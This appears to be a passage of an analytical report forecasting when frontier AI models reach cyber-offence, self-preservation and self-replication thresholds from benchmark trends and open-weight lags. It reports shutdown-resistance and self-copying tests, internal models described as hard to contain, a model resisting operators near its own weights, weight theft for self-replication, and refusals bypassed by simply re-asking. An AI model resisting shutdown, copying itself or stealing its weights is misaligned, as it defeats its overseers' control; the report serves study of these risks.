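Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models that don't reason step by step. At that rate, the best score would have risen from GPT-5's 150 to about 168 by November 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter that month put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, more than five months ahead of the trend.

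The same newsletter gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 169, which is 19 points above GPT-5. A generation can therefore be defined as any 19-point gain at the frontier, whatever companies call their products. At 14 points a year, a generation takes 16 months. Anthropic's models gained about 11.5 points between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November. That is a rate of nearly 28 points a year, or one generation every eight months. The faster rate agrees with METR's estimate that the rate of progress has doubled, but it rests on only two models, and the 90% interval for Fable 5 alone runs from 159 to 166.

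The index's weakness for cyber-offence is that it measures general capability. Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, scores only 1.4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, well within the margin of error. Yet a Claude Mythos model far outscored Sol on Booz Allen's test network. Models with similar index scores can therefore differ widely in offensive ability, and a gap in scores may not reflect a gap in that ability. If the model that OpenAI first treated as High was GPT-5.3 Codex, the distance from High to Critical was about 13 points, but two rulings by one company can't establish that the next such step will be the same size.

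The index is also a poor measure of the quality of ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are tied at the top of the index, but people graded Astra's work 17 points lower than Fable's.

Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that other work may not have gained as much. Computers can check answers in those two fields, which suits reinforcement learning. They can also check whether an exploit works, but it is much harder to check automatically whether a model can hide from a security team for a month. A trend fitted to the index may therefore overstate progress towards persistence.

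### Predicting scores from compute and benchmarks

Instead of extrapolating an index, some researchers try to predict how well future agents will do on a particular test. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of doing so. Two go straight from an input, either a model's release date or its training compute, to a benchmark score. The other four first predict a general measure of ability and then turn it into a score:

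z = a × x + b

y = 1 / (1 + e^−(c × z + d))

Here x is the date or the logarithm of compute, z is general ability, and y is the benchmark score as a fraction. The first equation is a straight line, and the second is an S-shaped curve because a score can't fall below zero or rise above 100%. The constants a, b, c and d come from fitting the equations to past models' results.

Pimpale and colleagues tried two measures of general ability. One is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. The other is a single combination of benchmark scores, called the first principal component. In *Observational Scaling Laws*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that this combination accounts for about 80% of the variation between models, because a model that is good at one benchmark is usually good at the others. The drawback is that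 forecasters must test a new family of models on several benchmarks before they can use the method to predict anything about it.

To measure the errors, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table shows the typical error for frontier models, in percentage points (the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large misses):

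| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute on both indirect routes, probably because it reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. Release dates are also public, whereas developers no longer disclose the compute used to train most frontier models.

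Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given ability about sixfold each year. If a developer also tripled its compute every year, its effective compute would grow 18-fold annually, compared with ninefold in Anthropic's worked example. It would then pass a fourfold increase, the trigger for Anthropic's full assessment, about every six months instead of every seven and a half.

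These errors come from short tests, some of which covered only two months. The method did worse over a longer period. Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo to forecast Cybench scores, and expected the best agents to reach 66% in January 2026. The best score at the end of 2025 was 82%. The 16-point error is well above the typical 9.5, though the forecast was still slightly closer than the median forecast in the AI Digest survey.

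The error looks larger when measured in time. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% around December 2026. Drawing their S-shaped curve through both forecasts puts 82% at about July, roughly six months after agents reached it. Anyone using the curve to count releases would have been off by more than two releases. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer.

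Even an accurate forecast of Cybench scores would not show when models will reach Critical. Scores stop at 100%, and a model that solves every hacking puzzle in the benchmark could still fail against a hardened browser. Forecasting the share of Irregular's real-system challenges that models solve would be more useful, but results have been published for only a few models, too few to fit a trend.

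### What changes the count most

Self-preservation has no agreed measure to put into the formula, which matters more than any error in a trend. Palisade's self-copying test has the best series of results, but Opus 4.6 scored so high on it that later models have little room to improve. The steps that nobody has demonstrated, such as surviving removal, have no comparable series of scores.

Inclination poses a more basic problem because the formula assumes steady growth. The tendency to resist shutdown has fallen to almost nothing after a change in one instruction, so a trend line through those results would reflect differences in prompts at least as much as differences between models.

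Elicitation has the largest effect of those measured so far. With a simple scaffold, Pimpale and colleagues got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software test, while the best public scaffold reached 62% with the same model. They forecast that well-elicited agents would reach 90% on that test around March 2026, and agents on their simple scaffold in January 2028. That gap of 22 months is almost nine releases. On Cybench the gap was only six months, or two to three releases, probably because fewer people had worked on scaffolds for it. The Lyptus study found an effect between these two: giving GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens improved its result as much as ten months of progress on the study's trend, or four releases.

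Weak elicitation makes models look further from a threshold than they are. A forecaster can correct the slope of the trend by comparing models under the same conditions, but will still overestimate the distance to the threshold.

Unreleased models could affect the count more than anyone outside the companies can tell. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, 47 days before Anthropic released the model, and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Anyone counting public releases was therefore at least six weeks behind, more than half of a typical interval. METR had also seen much more of Anthropic's internal evidence for its October assessment. But Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to exclude "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so outsiders can't use it to estimate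 where the internal frontier is.

The gap may have widened since. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did that, a model could cross a threshold before any further public release. Keeping a model internal limits misuse by outsiders but does much less about self-preservation, since a model that resisted its operators would do so inside the company, close to its own weights. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

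Stronger checkpoints of a single model have a smaller effect, usually less than one release. The later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview did better than the first on AISI's simulated networks, but counting releases would miss this improvement. The practical solution is to date each result by the checkpoint tested rather than by the model's launch.

### The distance from closed models to open ones

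The number of generations until frontier models reach a threshold doesn't include the further wait until open-weight models reach it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI measured that wait by looking for the closed model that each open-weight model matched. It tested the models on 70 of its hacking puzzles, with five attempts at each, and on its simulated networks.

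GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the puzzles as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out four months earlier. This was true at all four levels of difficulty, from tasks for technical people with little hacking experience to tasks for experts. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has many puzzles but few network ranges.

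At 2.5 months per release, a lag of four to seven months is about two or three releases, or at most half a major version. If the best closed models reached a 167-hour horizon in 9.5 months, as in the earlier calculation, open models would follow about 14 to 17 months from now. This assumes the lag stays constant while closed models advance quickly, and AISI doesn't predict that it will. Its comparison covers progress only up to February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made their large jumps.

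Those jumps test the assumption. A lag of four to seven months after Mythos Preview would bring open models to its level between August and November 2026. Kimi K3 had not reached that level in July and was furthest behind in building exploits. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Kimi K3 was only about four months behind the frontier, so open models may catch up later in exploit-building than in general ability. Not every new open model narrows the gap. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes Beam as competitive with GLM-5.2, which was by then five months old.

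The open models are cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was a much weaker attacker on the network, but a criminal could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. Safeguards added little to the cost, because when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a puzzle, AISI usually needed only to ask again.

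The count of generations to self-replication should use open-weight models, because their weights are public and don't have to be stolen. A closed frontier model may be two or three releases ahead in hacking skill and still be further from running a copy of itself on someone else's machine, because it would first have to steal its own weights.
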